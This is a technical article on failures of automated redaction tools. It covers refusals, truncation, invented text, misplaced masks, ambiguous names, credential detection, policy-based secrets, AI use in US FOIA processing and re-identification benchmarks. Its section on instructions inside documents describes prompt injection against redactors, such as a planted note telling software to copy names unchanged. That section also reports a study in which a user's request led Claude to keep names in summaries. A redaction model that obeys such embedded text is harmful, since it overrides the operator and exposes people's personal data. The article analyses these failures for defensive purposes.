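A model prompted to redact text may refuse, for example by replying that it can't process personal data. The program handles that reply like any other text. If the model was asked for the whole redacted message, the program saves the refusal as the redacted version. If the model was asked for a list of what to remove, the program may find no list and release the message unchanged. Note's *Nothing throws when redaction fails*, a summary of a developer's advice, recommends detecting refusals, redacting those documents with rules instead, and logging each case. It doesn't report how often models refuse.

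A wrong "nothing to remove" answer is harder to detect. Dorémus and colleagues trained their models to return the single word "ANONYMOUS" for a hospital note without identifiers. Their best model gave this answer for 29 notes that did contain identifiers, which is 3% of all the notes with identifiers and nearly half of the 63 notes on which the model failed. More than two thirds of the test notes had no identifiers, so a wrong "ANONYMOUS" doesn't stand out among the correct ones. A hospital that released such a note unchanged would release every identifier in it.

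Models also stop when they reach the operator's limit on output length. If the model is writing out the text, this cuts off the end of the document but leaks nothing. If it is listing what to remove, any items it hasn't yet listed stay in the released text. Brynjólfsson and colleagues ran B2NER, a model that lists names and numbers, on chunks of up to 2,048 tokens with an output limit of 512. At ten tokens per item, the limit allows about 50 items, and a page of account records could easily contain more. Many model services report why the output ended, so a program can detect the cutoff if the developer includes a check for it.

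A software update can also make a filter fail without raising an error. Brynjólfsson and colleagues found that newer versions of two supporting libraries made B2NER return empty output, so they kept the old ones. An operator who installed the newer versions would have a filter that ran normally but found nothing.

A model can also have a good typical score and still fail completely on some documents. On RedactionBench, GLM-5.1 had a median of 0.92 on 48 ordinary documents such as letters and forms, but its median was zero on data files and on logs. The table compares GLM-5.1 with three other large models. "Lowest fifth" is the score that a fifth of the documents did not exceed.

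| Model | How it had to answer | Files, median | Files, lowest fifth | Logs, median | Logs, lowest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | List of edits | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | List of marked snippets | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5 | One editing command | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.1 | One editing command | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A score of zero normally means that the filter covered none of the items it should always remove. Brynjólfsson and colleagues don't explain the zeros, but the answer format may have contributed. Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.1 had to put every replacement into a single command for sed, a text-editing program that gives some characters a special meaning. In a search for `user[ruth]`, for example, the brackets match any one of the letters inside them, so sed would leave the text "user[ruth]" in a log and report no error.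 The models differ in other ways, so the table can't show how much the format mattered.

### Text the model changed or made up

A model that writes out the whole document can drop, reword or add a sentence. Kuo and colleagues looked for such changes in their hospital records by reading the outputs and by comparing them with the originals on two measures. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many sequences of one to four words the two texts share. Levenshtein distance is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

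| Filter | BLEU | Levenshtein distance | Invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.931 | 67 | Not applicable |
| GPT-4, ten examples | 0.920 | 53 | None seen |
| Llama 3 8B, five examples | 0.769 | 71 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B, ten examples | 0.693 | 106 | None seen |
| Gemma 7B, ten examples | 0.031 | 742 | Yes, throughout |

Gemma 7B added medical history, including an injury "sustained one month back", along with treatment advice and translations into other languages. Llama 3 8B and Phi-3, another small model, added long strings of punctuation and comments on the task, such as a statement that the text contained no identifiers. They did this with up to five examples in the prompt but not with ten. Kuo and colleagues saw no invented text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or the four specialist models. They don't report how many records the smaller models affected. A current model is unlikely to do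 as badly as Gemma, but a single invented symptom in an otherwise faithful record would be much harder to notice.

The two measures detect failures as large as Gemma's, but they can't distinguish unwanted changes from masking. Llama's BLEU score fell when the invented text disappeared, presumably because the model was masking more of the record. A filter that removed nothing would score a perfect 1. Before tuning, the specialist model AnonCAT missed most phone numbers but scored 0.948, higher than the clinician.

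An average can also hide small changes. Dorémus and colleagues report a BLEU score above 0.986 and conclude that their models did not significantly alter the notes. The notes averaged 439 characters, or roughly 75 words, and a note of that length that loses one word scores about 0.97. If the reported score is an average over notes, two in five notes could each have lost a word, such as "not".

Models can invent masks as well. In an example from Garza and colleagues, the input is "Thank you for your interest." and the model returns a sentence thanking `<NAME>` for their interest. Nothing has leaked, but anyone who reads the output will believe the original named somebody.

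### Masks in the wrong place

A filter can find the right text and still mask the wrong characters. Suppose two detectors search this line:

`Ruth Okafor: 020 7946 0182 after six`

One finds a name at characters 1 to 11, and the other finds a phone number at characters 14 to 26. The software masks the name first. "[NAME]" is five characters shorter than "Ruth Okafor", so the rest of the line moves five places to the left. The software then masks characters 14 to 26 of the new line:

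`[NAME]: 020 7[PHONE]r six`

The start of the number remains, and most of the word "after" is gone. The software can avoid this by masking from the end of the text to the beginning, so that no mask shifts a span that still needs masking. Note recommends running both detectors on the original text and merging their results before masking anything.

Positions can also shift because two programs count differently. In UTF-8, the most common way of storing text, é takes two bytes. If the detector counts characters and the masking program counts bytes, each é before a name in a French hospital note moves the mask one byte further from the name.

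**Repeated names.** A filter may mask a name in one sentence and leave it in the next. Garza and colleagues give the example "Here's what Jordan emailed on the 22nd", in which a model masks the date but not the name. The same model might easily mask "Mr Jordan" a page later. Numbered labels make a miss worse. Note recommends labels such as [NAME 1] and [NAME 2] so that readers can follow who did what, but if one "Jordan" survives in a sentence that clearly refers to [NAME 1], a reader can fill in that label everywhere. Software can reduce the risk by searching the whole document for every name the filter masked, and for the parts of that name. This causes some over-redaction, since masking every "Jordan" would also mask the country's name.

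**Chunk boundaries.** Software often divides a long document into chunks that fit the model. If the chunks don't overlap, the boundary cuts through any item that starts too close to the end of one. For items of s tokens and chunks of c tokens,

share of items cut = (s − 1) ÷ c

A ten-token address has a 9 ÷ 512, or 1.8%, chance of being split between 512-token chunks. The filter may still recognise one half of a split address, but it has less text to identify it by. For several models, Brynjólfsson and colleagues overlapped neighbouring chunks by 64 tokens, so any item of up to 64 tokens appeared whole in at least one chunk.

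**Second runs.** A hosted model can mark different items when it processes the same document again, perhaps after a timeout or before a corrected release. Suppose it catches an item with 95% probability on each run, independently, and the operator publishes both versions. A reader who compares them can recover the item if either run missed it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The true figure is probably lower because the model will tend to miss the same items twice. An operator should still replace the old version wherever possible and log which model and prompt produced each version.

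### Names that look like minerals

Some names get through because the model mistakes them for something else. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real human names that differ by one character from the name of a place, organisation, mineral, bacterium or syndrome, excluding exact matches.

GPT-4o then wrote short texts that make sense whether the missing word names a person or a thing. In a typical example, somebody finds "traces of Adomite" at a work site, and the next sentence mentions a culprit who has left. Adomite is a surname that resembles "adamite", a mineral. The researchers chose five texts for each type of name, which gave about 60,000 test cases. For comparison, they put 400 popular American first names into all 25 texts.

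They tested ten language models, a commercial detection tool, and Flair, an older model that labels names in text. The table covers seven of these twelve filters and shows the percentage of names each one labelled as a person.

| Filter | Popular names | Like a place | Like an organisation | Like a mineral | Average of all five types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 99.2% | 96% | 70% | 55% | 80% |
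| DeepSeek R1 | 99.6% | 98% | 46% | 61% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5% | 95% | 76% | 60% | 78% |
| Flair | 96.5% | 93% | 83% | 41% | 76% |
| PrivateAI (commercial) | 99.5% | 99% | 65% | 18% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 85% | 67% | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.2% | 86% | 47% | 3% | 47% |

A wrong label would not always cause a leak. The models often labelled organisation-like names as organisations, and a filter that also removes organisations would still have masked them. The mineral-like names are more worrying because the models tended to leave them out of their answers.

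The same name could also get different labels in different texts. GPT-4o was inconsistent for at least 40% of the ambiguous names. Most of the filters were consistent for about 90% of the popular names. The texts were separate and two sentences long, so the result doesn't measure how often a model labels a name inconsistently within one document, where it has more evidence about who each name refers to.

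The texts were deliberately difficult. When 22 volunteers labelled a selection, they marked 79% of the popular names as people, but also 40% of the names of things. They recognised 54% of the ambiguous names that models often got wrong. The table is therefore a poor guide to the leak rate on ordinary documents, which usually give more context and contain few names that differ by one letter from the name of a mineral. It is better evidence about whose names are at risk of leaking. A filter with 98% recall on popular names may do far worse on rare ones, and a test set of common names would not reveal this. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

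### Instructions inside the document

A prompted redactor receives the operator's instructions and the document as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, but nothing in this design guarantees that a model will treat the document only as material to redact. A sentence in the document can therefore change what the model does. Deliberately adding such a sentence is called prompt injection. For example, someone could begin a customer list with a note saying that all the names are invented and that any software should copy them unchanged.

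People also write such sentences innocently. Okafor might ask the support desk to keep her surname exactly as she spells it, because the last reply got it wrong. She is addressing the staff, but the redactor receives the request first.

Pham and colleagues tested this innocent version on Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude without exposing their private details. In one step, Clio prompts Claude to summarise a conversation without including any proper nouns. The researchers simulated users who asked for a paraphrase of one of the ambiguous texts. In half the tests, the user also asked Claude to keep the name intact "even if it looks like a typo". The table shows how often the name appeared in the summary.

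| The name resembles | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| A place | 7.2% | 29.8% |
| An organisation | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| A syndrome | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| A mineral | 11.3% | 35.4% |
| A bacterium | 1.0% | 24.9% |
| Average | 3.9% | 18.2% |
| Popular first names, for comparison | 7.6% | 7.6% |

The request made no difference to popular names, so Claude did not follow every instruction it found. It seems to have followed the request mainly when the name could be mistaken for a technical term that the summary was allowed to include. The popular names that leaked were mostly also place names, such as Austin and Virginia.

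Clio then has a model rate each summary from 1 (identifies someone) to 5 (doesn't). Pham and colleagues gave that model the summaries in which a name had leaked. Including a popular name almost always lowered the rating, but for ambiguous names about 10% of the ratings stayed the same or rose, presumably because the second model also mistook the name for a thing. A second language model therefore helps less as a checker than it might seem to.

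This experiment measured summaries, so it doesn't give a recall figure for a redactor that masks spans. Such a redactor faces the same problem, but its design limits the damage. If the model only lists what to remove, an instruction in the document can make it miss something but can't make the program rewrite the rest of the text.

Token classifiers don't follow instructions, so they process a request to keep a name intact as more text to label. The surrounding words can still cause errors, as false descriptions did with Privacy Filter in OpenAI's test. Flair's recall fell by 20 percentage points on the ambiguous names. Patterns for phone numbers aren't affected by instructions or descriptions, but they can't find a surname. Pham and colleagues suggest combining language models with older name detectors such as Flair, which rarely missed a name completely, but they caution that this is no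 guarantee.

### Checking the output

Software can detect many silent failures without knowing which items in a document are sensitive. Five checks cover most of them:

1. **Block unprocessed documents.** The software releases a document only after every step has reported success. A timeout or an empty reply holds the document back. The opposite arrangement, in which text passes through when the filter doesn't answer, can make even a crash silent.
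2. **Detect refusals.** A reply that contains neither a valid list nor most of the original text is not a redaction. An empty list is valid, so documents with nothing to remove need a second filter.
3. **Compare the text outside the masks.** Everything the filter didn't mask must match the original, character for character.
4. **Search for known values.** The support desk knows the customer's name, phone number and e-mail address from her account, and none of them should appear in the output.
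5. **Compare lengths and counts.** Every listed item should produce at least one mask, each mask should replace a plausible amount of text, and the number of documents should be the same before and after.

Take a shortened version of Okafor's message:

> Ruth Okafor can't log in again. Ring 020 7946 0182 after six. Ruth is the only vet on Skerry Island.

A model writes it out like this:

> [NAME] can't log in. Ring [PHONE] after six. Ruth is the only vet on Skerry Island.

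The software compares the text outside the masks by splitting the output at the labels, which leaves two pieces, "can't log in. Ring" and everything after [PHONE]. Both must appear in the original in the same order, and the last piece must reach the end of the original. The first piece doesn't appear in the original, which has "again" before the full stop, so the check fails and the software holds the message back.

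On a second attempt, the model keeps "again", and both pieces match. The software can now work out from the gaps between the pieces that [NAME] replaced "Ruth Okafor" and [PHONE] replaced the number. But the search for known values finds "Ruth" in the last sentence, so the message fails again.

The length check is needed because the comparison has a gap of its own. Suppose the output stops early:

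> [NAME] can't log in again. Ring [PHONE]

The only piece of text outside the masks matches the original, and since the output ends with the label [PHONE], the software treats the rest of the original as the text that label replaced. That text is 63 characters long, far too long for a phone number. Limiting the replaced text to, say, 25 characters would stop the message.

The third attempt produces this:

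> [NAME] can't log in again. Ring [PHONE] after six. [NAME] is the only vet on Skerry Island.

It passes all five checks, and anyone who looks up the island's vet can still identify Okafor.

Other failures also pass the comparison. If Okafor had mentioned a colleague, the desk would have had no record of the name to search for, so it could not have caught the name if the model left it in. When an instruction in the text causes a miss, the output is still a faithful copy of the original, so it passes. Over-redaction also passes if each mask is short. The comparison cannot detect errors in designs where the program itself copies the unmasked text, because that text always matches.

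The search for known values helps more when it covers what the filter tends to miss. In the Bordeaux study, searching for each patient's name would have caught at most one of the 63 failed notes. Most of the others still contained a place name, so searching for local facilities and towns, including the abbreviations staff use, would probably have caught many more.

Operators can also test the whole system with made-up documents. In *hardening redaction in my pi*, Spence describes planting dummy secrets in six test cases for a coding assistant, then searching its messages, tool results and session files and finding no leaks. Note recommends test documents without any identifiers, in which every mask is an error. Running both kinds of test after each change of model, prompt or library, before processing real documents, would reveal an update that made a filter return nothing. But planted values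 only reveal the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for.

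## Confidential information and credentials

The dummy values planted in such tests are usually passwords or access keys, which are fixed strings that anyone who finds them can use. Organisations also keep other information secret, such as the lowest price they would accept in a negotiation. An employee can express that price in many ways, such as "we'd settle for 40" or "don't go below what we paid last year", and no pattern in the wording marks it as confidential. The price is secret only because of the organisation's policy on what outsiders may know, and it may stop being secret once the organisation signs the deal.

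### Finding passwords and keys

Passwords, access keys and similar strings are called credentials. Some are easy to find because the service that issues them starts each one with the same letters. Amazon's cloud service, for example, issues access key IDs that begin with AKIA, followed by 16 capital letters or digits, so this pattern finds them:

`\bAKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}\b`

The ID works like a username, though. The secret key that goes with it has 40 characters and no fixed prefix, so the software has to search for it separately. The pattern also matches AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE, a made-up ID from Amazon's documentation that doesn't give access to anything.

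Okafor's password, Tulip-Harbour-88, has no prefix either. For such strings, software can measure how random the characters look, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string that a given character makes up, and the sum runs over all the different characters. The password has 16 characters. Four of them (u, r, 8 and the hyphen) appear twice and eight appear once, so

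H = 4 × (2/16) × 3 + 8 × (1/16) × 4 = 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 bits per character

But "background-image", an ordinary term in web page code, also has 16 characters and scores 3.75, so a threshold low enough to catch the password would flag that term too.

Entropy works better on long strings. A 16-character string can't score above 4 bits per character, while a random string of 40 letters and digits usually scores more than 4.5, which ordinary words rarely do. But code also contains many random-looking strings that aren't secret, such as checksums and version identifiers.

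A model can also use the surrounding code. It could learn to mask the value in `password = "Tulip-Harbour-88"` and leave the one in `password = "your-password-here"`. OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to make this distinction, and its "secret" category excludes placeholders and example keys. The filter can still miss new key formats, project-specific ones, and keys that the surrounding code splits up. It can also mask harmless checksums and sample keys.

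### Privacy Filter on program code

OpenAI tested the filter on CredData, a set of code files labeled to distinguish real credentials from strings that only resemble them. At the token level, its recall was 0.965 and its precision was 0.747. Its F1 for whole spans was 0.617.

Suppose the credentials in a company's code base add up to 10,000 tokens. At these rates, the filter would mask 9,650 of them and miss 350. It would also mask about 3,270 harmless tokens, and a program may no longer run if one of those is part of a variable name or checksum.

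The 350 missed tokens could be the ends of a few long keys or many entire short passwords. For example, if a file had one private key of 1,000 tokens and seven passwords of five tokens each, a filter that caught the key and missed every password would have a token recall of 96.6%, about the same as Privacy Filter's.

Span F1 counts each credential once, whatever its length, but treats it as found only if the filter marks exactly the right characters. If the filter also masks the quotation marks around Okafor's password, nothing leaks, but the result counts as both a miss and a false positive. Leaving "88" uncovered counts the same way. The score of 0.617 therefore doesn't mean that 38% of the credentials stayed readable. Someone cleaning a code base needs to know how many credentials kept a usable part, and neither measure shows this.

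Labelling mistakes explain little of the low precision. After OpenAI corrected the labels, precision rose only to 0.750 and span F1 to 0.624. The high recall may depend on clues in code, where a variable's name often describes its value. In the test that compared secrets with and without clues, the filter missed most secrets that stood alone.

These results suggest using the filter to search code rather than to edit it. A developer can check a list of suspected credentials in which a quarter of the marked text is harmless, but repairing a program after automatic masking is much more work. The developer should also replace every real credential with a new one and cancel the old one at the service that issued it. Version-control software keeps earlier copies of each file, so a password deleted from the current copy is still readable in the history, but this matters much less once the password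 no longer works.

AI agents can spread credentials further. If an agent runs a command that lists a server's settings, the output may include passwords. The agent's software may save that output in a log and send it to the model again at every later step. A filter therefore has to process the output before the software stores or sends it. The recall on CredData may not apply to such logs, since logs were among Privacy Filter's weak points on RedactionBench.

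### Secrets that depend on a policy

A company can cancel a leaked password, but it can't take back a negotiating position that the other side has read. To find such information, a filter needs the company's policy as well as the text. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested how well language models apply written policies. It is a separate benchmark from RedactionBench.

RedacBench contains 514 texts: 342 e-mails from the energy company Enron, 136 from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state and 36 student essays. Its 187 policies range from keeping instructors' names private to protecting all strategic business information. A language model drafted the policies from the texts and broke each text into propositions, the smallest pieces of information that a reader could infer from it. Two annotators then corrected the results. This produced 8,053 propositions, each labelled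 with any policies it violates.

After a filter has processed a text, another model judges which propositions a reader could still infer. The benchmark then calculates two scores:

security = sensitive propositions removed ÷ all sensitive propositions

utility = harmless propositions kept ÷ all harmless propositions

Security is therefore a kind of recall, measured over facts instead of spans. Masking a name does not count if the rest of the text still reveals who the person is.

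In one of the Enron e-mails, Phillip Allen asks a contact called Jim for help in financing a block of flats. Allen mentions a "forward commitment", a lender's promise to provide a loan later. The table shortens the ten propositions that the benchmark lists for this e-mail. The sensitivity labels and the two filtered versions are invented. They assume a policy that protects the terms and timing of deals. The masked version covers only "forward commitment" and "San Marcos". The rewritten version reads:

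> Jim, I'm working on a property project with a builder and perhaps some other investors. Could you help us look for a loan, and explain how people usually pay for projects like this? Phillip Allen

| Proposition | Sensitive | Masked | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Allen, a builder and possibly others are involved | No | Kept | Kept |
| 2. Allen wants interim financing without personal guarantees | Yes | Kept | Removed |
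| 3. A forward commitment could reduce the equity needed | Yes | Removed | Removed |
| 4. The land purchase should close in mid-January | Yes | Kept | Removed |
| 5. The builder's financial statement will go to a financing contact in confidence | No | Kept | Removed |
| 6. The project has 134 flats | No | Kept | Removed |
| 7. It is in San Marcos | No | Removed | Removed |
| 8. One idea is a forward commitment to reduce equity | Yes | Removed | Removed |
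| 9. Allen wants to know how such deals are normally financed | No | Kept | Kept |
| 10. Allen wants to understand the move to permanent financing | No | Kept | Removed |

Masking removes two of the four sensitive propositions and keeps five of the six harmless ones, for a security score of 50% and a utility score of 83%. Rewriting scores 100% for security and 33% for utility. The example also shows a weakness in the benchmark. Propositions 3 and 8 state the same fact, so removing that fact counts twice. If it counted once, masking's security score would be 33%.

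### Masking against rewriting

Jeon and colleagues tested 11 language models from 2025 in this way. For masking, they prompted the model to mask whatever violated the policy. For rewriting, they adapted the guess-and-edit loop, so that the model first listed the violations and then replaced them with more general wording. The table shows security and utility for five of the models.

| Model | Security, masking | Security, one rewrite | Security, two rewrites | Utility, masking | Utility, one rewrite | Utility, two rewrites |
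|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 72.3% | 77.1% | 80.2% | 48.7% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.8% | 63.4% | 80.9% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40.7% | 64.1% | 61.7% | 76.8% | 52.6% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% | 59.5% | 68.5% | 78.3% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.6% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 72.8% | 59.1% | 44.4% |

Across all 11 models, masking removed between 35.9% and 51.6% of the sensitive propositions. Rewriting removed at most 80.9%, but that version kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones. At those rates, a company that used it on a contract file would lose most of the information it could share and still leak about a fifth of what it wanted to protect.

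Masking and rewriting overlapped somewhat in practice. In a sample e-mail praising an employee, the "masked" version replaces the mention of a pipeline explosion with "significant events". Masking that left the other words unchanged might have scored differently.

Rewriting can also add false information. Jeon and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's rewrites with the originals and found that 3.36% of the propositions in the rewrites had no support in the originals. Changing "Patti" to "Alice" counts as an error by this measure, so some of the errors may have been harmless name substitutions, but an invented deadline in a contract would be more serious.

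The researchers also redacted the texts by hand. Their most cautious version scored 72.6% for security and 57.5% for utility, and another scored 62.8% and 85.2%. Qwen3-4B reached almost the same security as the second version with one rewrite, but kept only 59.1% of the harmless propositions. The researchers had built the benchmark, so ordinary staff might do worse. Still, their results show that a filter could keep far more harmless text than Qwen3-4B did at that level of security.

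The percentages depend heavily on which model is the judge. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the judge of GPT-4.1's masked texts, security rose from 36.4% to 86.6% and utility fell from 82.0% to 36.8%. Masked names may explain part of this change. Propositions 1, 2, 9 and 10 in the table all mention Allen, so if a filter masked that name, a strict judge could count all four as removed, even though readers could still see that somebody wanted a loan without personal guarantees. Rewriting removed more than masking whichever model was the judge, so the ranking of the two methods is better evidence than the percentages.

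Jeon and colleagues also gave each policy a severity from 1 to 5 and counted violations of severe policies more heavily. The weighting lowered the security scores by at most one percentage point. They suggest that severe policies are harder to apply, but 85% of the policies had a severity of 4 or 5, so the weighting could hardly change the scores.

Filters for chats and agent logs may also have to process each message before the next one arrives, which makes their task harder. When GPT-4.1-nano rewrote the benchmark's texts a piece at a time, its security score fell from 64.1% to 55.2%. A sentence such as "let's wait until the 14th" may seem harmless until a later message reveals that the company will announce a merger that day. Operators who can wait until the conversation ends should therefore filter all of it again before releasing it.

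### Over-redaction in public records

A company that masks too much of its own file still has the original, but someone who requests government records sees only the redacted copy. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records on request, except for parts that fall under exemptions such as national security or personal privacy. Over-redaction withholds information the requester is legally entitled to, and the requester may be unable to tell which redactions are wrong.

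The law also limits how an agency can use a language model. According to *AI Meets FOIA Law* (Coyle, 2026), an AI system would have to separate out the parts of a record that the agency can reasonably release and identify the exemption behind every redaction. It would also have to work on a copy, leaving the stored record unaltered. A rewritten document would not meet these requirements, because the requester is entitled to the remaining words of the record. Agencies therefore have to mask text, and on RedacBench masking protected policy-defined secrets less well than rewriting did.

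In September 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that US Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), planned to have Google's AI tools suggest redactions. According to 24matins' *L'IA va aider l'État américain à noircir ses documents* (2026), which summarises the report, DHS planned to use the tools on more than 10% of its Freedom of Information Act requests by the end of that month. The article puts this at 100,000 to 140,000 documents, but the figure probably refers to requests, since DHS receives over a million a year and each can cover many documents.

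Other agencies are trying similar tools. The Department of the Interior uses Microsoft software to find messages that may fall under lawyer-client confidentiality, and the Justice Department uses a tool called aiWARE to redact video. The Department of Health and Human Services is developing its own system, FRED. Robles (2026) reported on November 30, in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*, that the department was testing AI on its FOIA requests.

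DHS staff are supposed to make the final decisions, and 24matins reports that they will examine the files before release. Customs and Border Protection's general AI directive, which applies beyond public records, is quoted in *Here are Custom and Border Protection's rules for using AI* as saying that staff "should review and verify any AI-generated content" before they share it or act on it. The quoted text doesn't specify whether a reviewer must read the whole record or only the suggested masks. A reviewer who checks only the masks can undo over-redaction but won't find anything the software missed.

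Removing a mask also takes more effort than accepting it. The reviewer has to decide that no exemption applies, and may expect more trouble over a leak than over an unnecessary redaction. Staff now have less time for such decisions. Federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 requests in the 2025 fiscal year, 13.7% more than the year before, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary*. OGIS, the federal FOIA ombudsman, reports in *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) that 25 large agencies lost 16% of their full-time FOIA staff over the same period. If requests to those agencies grew at the overall rate, each remaining employee had about 35% more requests to handle.

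Critics expect the software to make over-redaction worse. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*, Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that agencies already redact too much and that an AI system trained on their past responses will do the same. This is a strong objection to a system that learns from old redactions. It applies less directly to a general model that follows written instructions, although those instructions could be just as cautious. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union accepts that AI might help find documents, but considers redaction a legal question that AI isn't ready to answer.

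The argument for using AI is that delays also keep information from the public. DHS ended the 2025 fiscal year with 245,572 FOIA requests pending. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated requests for journalists, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that a simple request to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days. Many reporters no longer use FOIA for anything more urgent than a book. Human reviewers also over-redact, as the largely manual review of the Epstein files showed.

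Marshall would accept AI for low-risk tasks such as acknowledging requests and removing duplicate documents, and wants agencies to assess the risks before using it for anything else. Federal rules don't clearly require such assessments. The White House budget office's 2025 memo on AI requires extra precautions for "high-impact" uses, but FOIA processing is not among the uses presumed to be high-impact. According to FedScoop, DHS has classified its planned redaction tool as not high-impact, which exempts the tool from some risk-management requirements. The Justice Department has issued no guidance on AI in FOIA work, although a federal advisory subcommittee called for it in 2024.

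Software can withhold too much when sorting documents for relevance as well as when redacting them. Customs and Border Protection also uses RelativityOne, a document-review platform with a feature that learns from reviewers' decisions and can then tag documents as relevant or irrelevant by itself. A requester can see a redaction and appeal against it, but may never learn that a document exists if the software wrongly tags it as irrelevant and nobody checks.

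Marshall also proposes testing whether each use of AI gets non-exempt information to the public faster and in greater quantity. For redaction, an agency could have experienced staff process a sample of requests without the software's suggestions, while other staff process the same requests with them. Comparing the two groups would show how much time the suggestions saved and which passages only one group masked. A lawyer could then check those passages against the exemptions to separate needless masks from necessary ones that the unaided staff missed.

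## Identifying people after their details are masked

A lawyer who checks each mask against the law may still overlook what a reader could work out from the words between the masks. Suppose a filter that removes only names has processed this message to the support desk:

> This is [NAME], born 9 March 1985. I've moved to Marlby and started work as a dental nurse, so please change the address on my account.

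Marlby is an invented town of 100,000 people. If one person in 75 was born in 1985, about 1,333 people in Marlby share the customer's year of birth, and three or four share the exact date. If one person in 400 is a dental nurse, the customer is almost certainly the only dental nurse in town born on that date.

A combination of ordinary details can identify a person even when their name is masked. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that ZIP code, date of birth and gender single out between 63% and 87% of Americans. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a redacted text that still describes a 37-year-old woman who works as a nephrologist in Brisbane. Clues also add up across documents, and Ford and colleagues note that several records from the same patient are riskier together.

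### From shared facts to a risk

If exactly k people share all the facts a reader has recovered, and the reader picks one of them at random, the guess is right with probability 1/k. Usually nobody knows k, so the publisher has to estimate it from population statistics. If m is the average number of other people who would match, averaging over the possible values of k gives approximately

risk = (1 − e⁻ᵐ) ÷ m

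For the customer in Marlby, the results are:

| Facts left in the text | Others who match, on average | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Town | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| Town, job | 250 | 0.4% |
| Town, date of birth | 3.7 | 27% |
| Town, year of birth, job | 3.3 | 29% |
| Town, date of birth, job | 0.009 | 99.5% |

Recall doesn't reflect these differences because it weights every fact equally. If one filter masks only the job and another only the date of birth, both have a recall of 33% because each masks one of three facts, but the first leaves a risk of 27% and the second a risk of 0.4%.

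The table multiplies the shares, which assumes that the facts are unrelated, but often they are related. Krčo and colleagues point out that a 30-year-old female chief executive is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one, because fewer people fit the description. A realistic estimate needs data on how often the facts occur together.

### How RAT-Bench works

Krčo and colleagues took such data from a US Census Bureau survey and built RAT-Bench, which measures how many people an attacker can still identify after a tool has processed a text. For each test:

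1. They choose a survey record and five of nine indirect identifiers: state, gender, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. The five must single the person out in the US population with a probability above 90%.
2. They add one invented direct identifier: a name, social security number, card number, phone number, postal address or e-mail address. A name has to suit the person's gender and year of birth.
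3. GPT-4.1 writes a medical consultation, chatbot conversation or meeting that mentions all six details.
4. The tool processes the text.
5. GPT-4.1, now acting as the attacker, guesses each detail from what is left.

Krčo and colleagues set the risk of re-identification at 100% if the attacker guesses the direct identifier correctly. Otherwise, they calculate it from the correctly guessed indirect identifiers, using a method that Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye published in 2019. They count a person as re-identified if the risk exceeds 20%, which corresponds to fewer than five people sharing the guessed details. They call this threshold lenient, since some guidance accepts a risk of at most 5%.

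The texts come in three levels of difficulty. At the first, the speaker states details in standard form, such as "California". At the second, the speaker uses an unusual form, such as "cali". At the third, the text contains no direct identifiers and only implies the details, for example by mentioning that the speaker takes the BART, the San Francisco area's rail network, to work.

The table gives the share of people re-identified for some of the 12 tools.

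| Tool | Standard form | Unusual form | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure AI Language | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GLiNER | 67% | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, Anthropic's prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Anthropic's prompt | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

These percentages are useful for comparing tools, but they don't estimate the risk for an ordinary document, because the researchers chose people who were easy to single out. Small differences also mean little with only 100 profiles. One tool scored 37% on implied details, which is worse than using no tool.

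Azure kept the risk low but often masked harmless words such as "patient". In one text, it masked the word "people" but left a name that the speaker had spelled out letter by letter. GPT-4.1 left a slightly higher risk on standard text but kept much more of the text intact.

When details were in standard form, the tools caught most direct identifiers, and the remaining risk came mainly from indirect ones. Among these, most tools did reasonably well only on dates of birth, and for some other types they rarely protected more than a fifth of the people. When details were in unusual form, direct identifiers became the main problem for tools based on name recognition. GPT-4.1 still removed nearly all direct identifiers, so most of the increase in its remaining risk, from 26% to 58%, probably came from indirect ones.

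Summaries gave much better protection. When GPT-4.1 was given Clio's prompt, which asks for a summary of at most two sentences, 4% of people could still be identified from stated details and 1% from implied ones. But a summary that short can't replace the document for someone who needs it.

### When the operator knows what to hide

The guess-and-edit loop of Staab and colleagues removes clues to a list of attributes, so Krčo and colleagues ran it with four lists.

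| List given to the loop | Standard form | Unusual form | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 types used in the benchmark | 2% | 18% | 18% |
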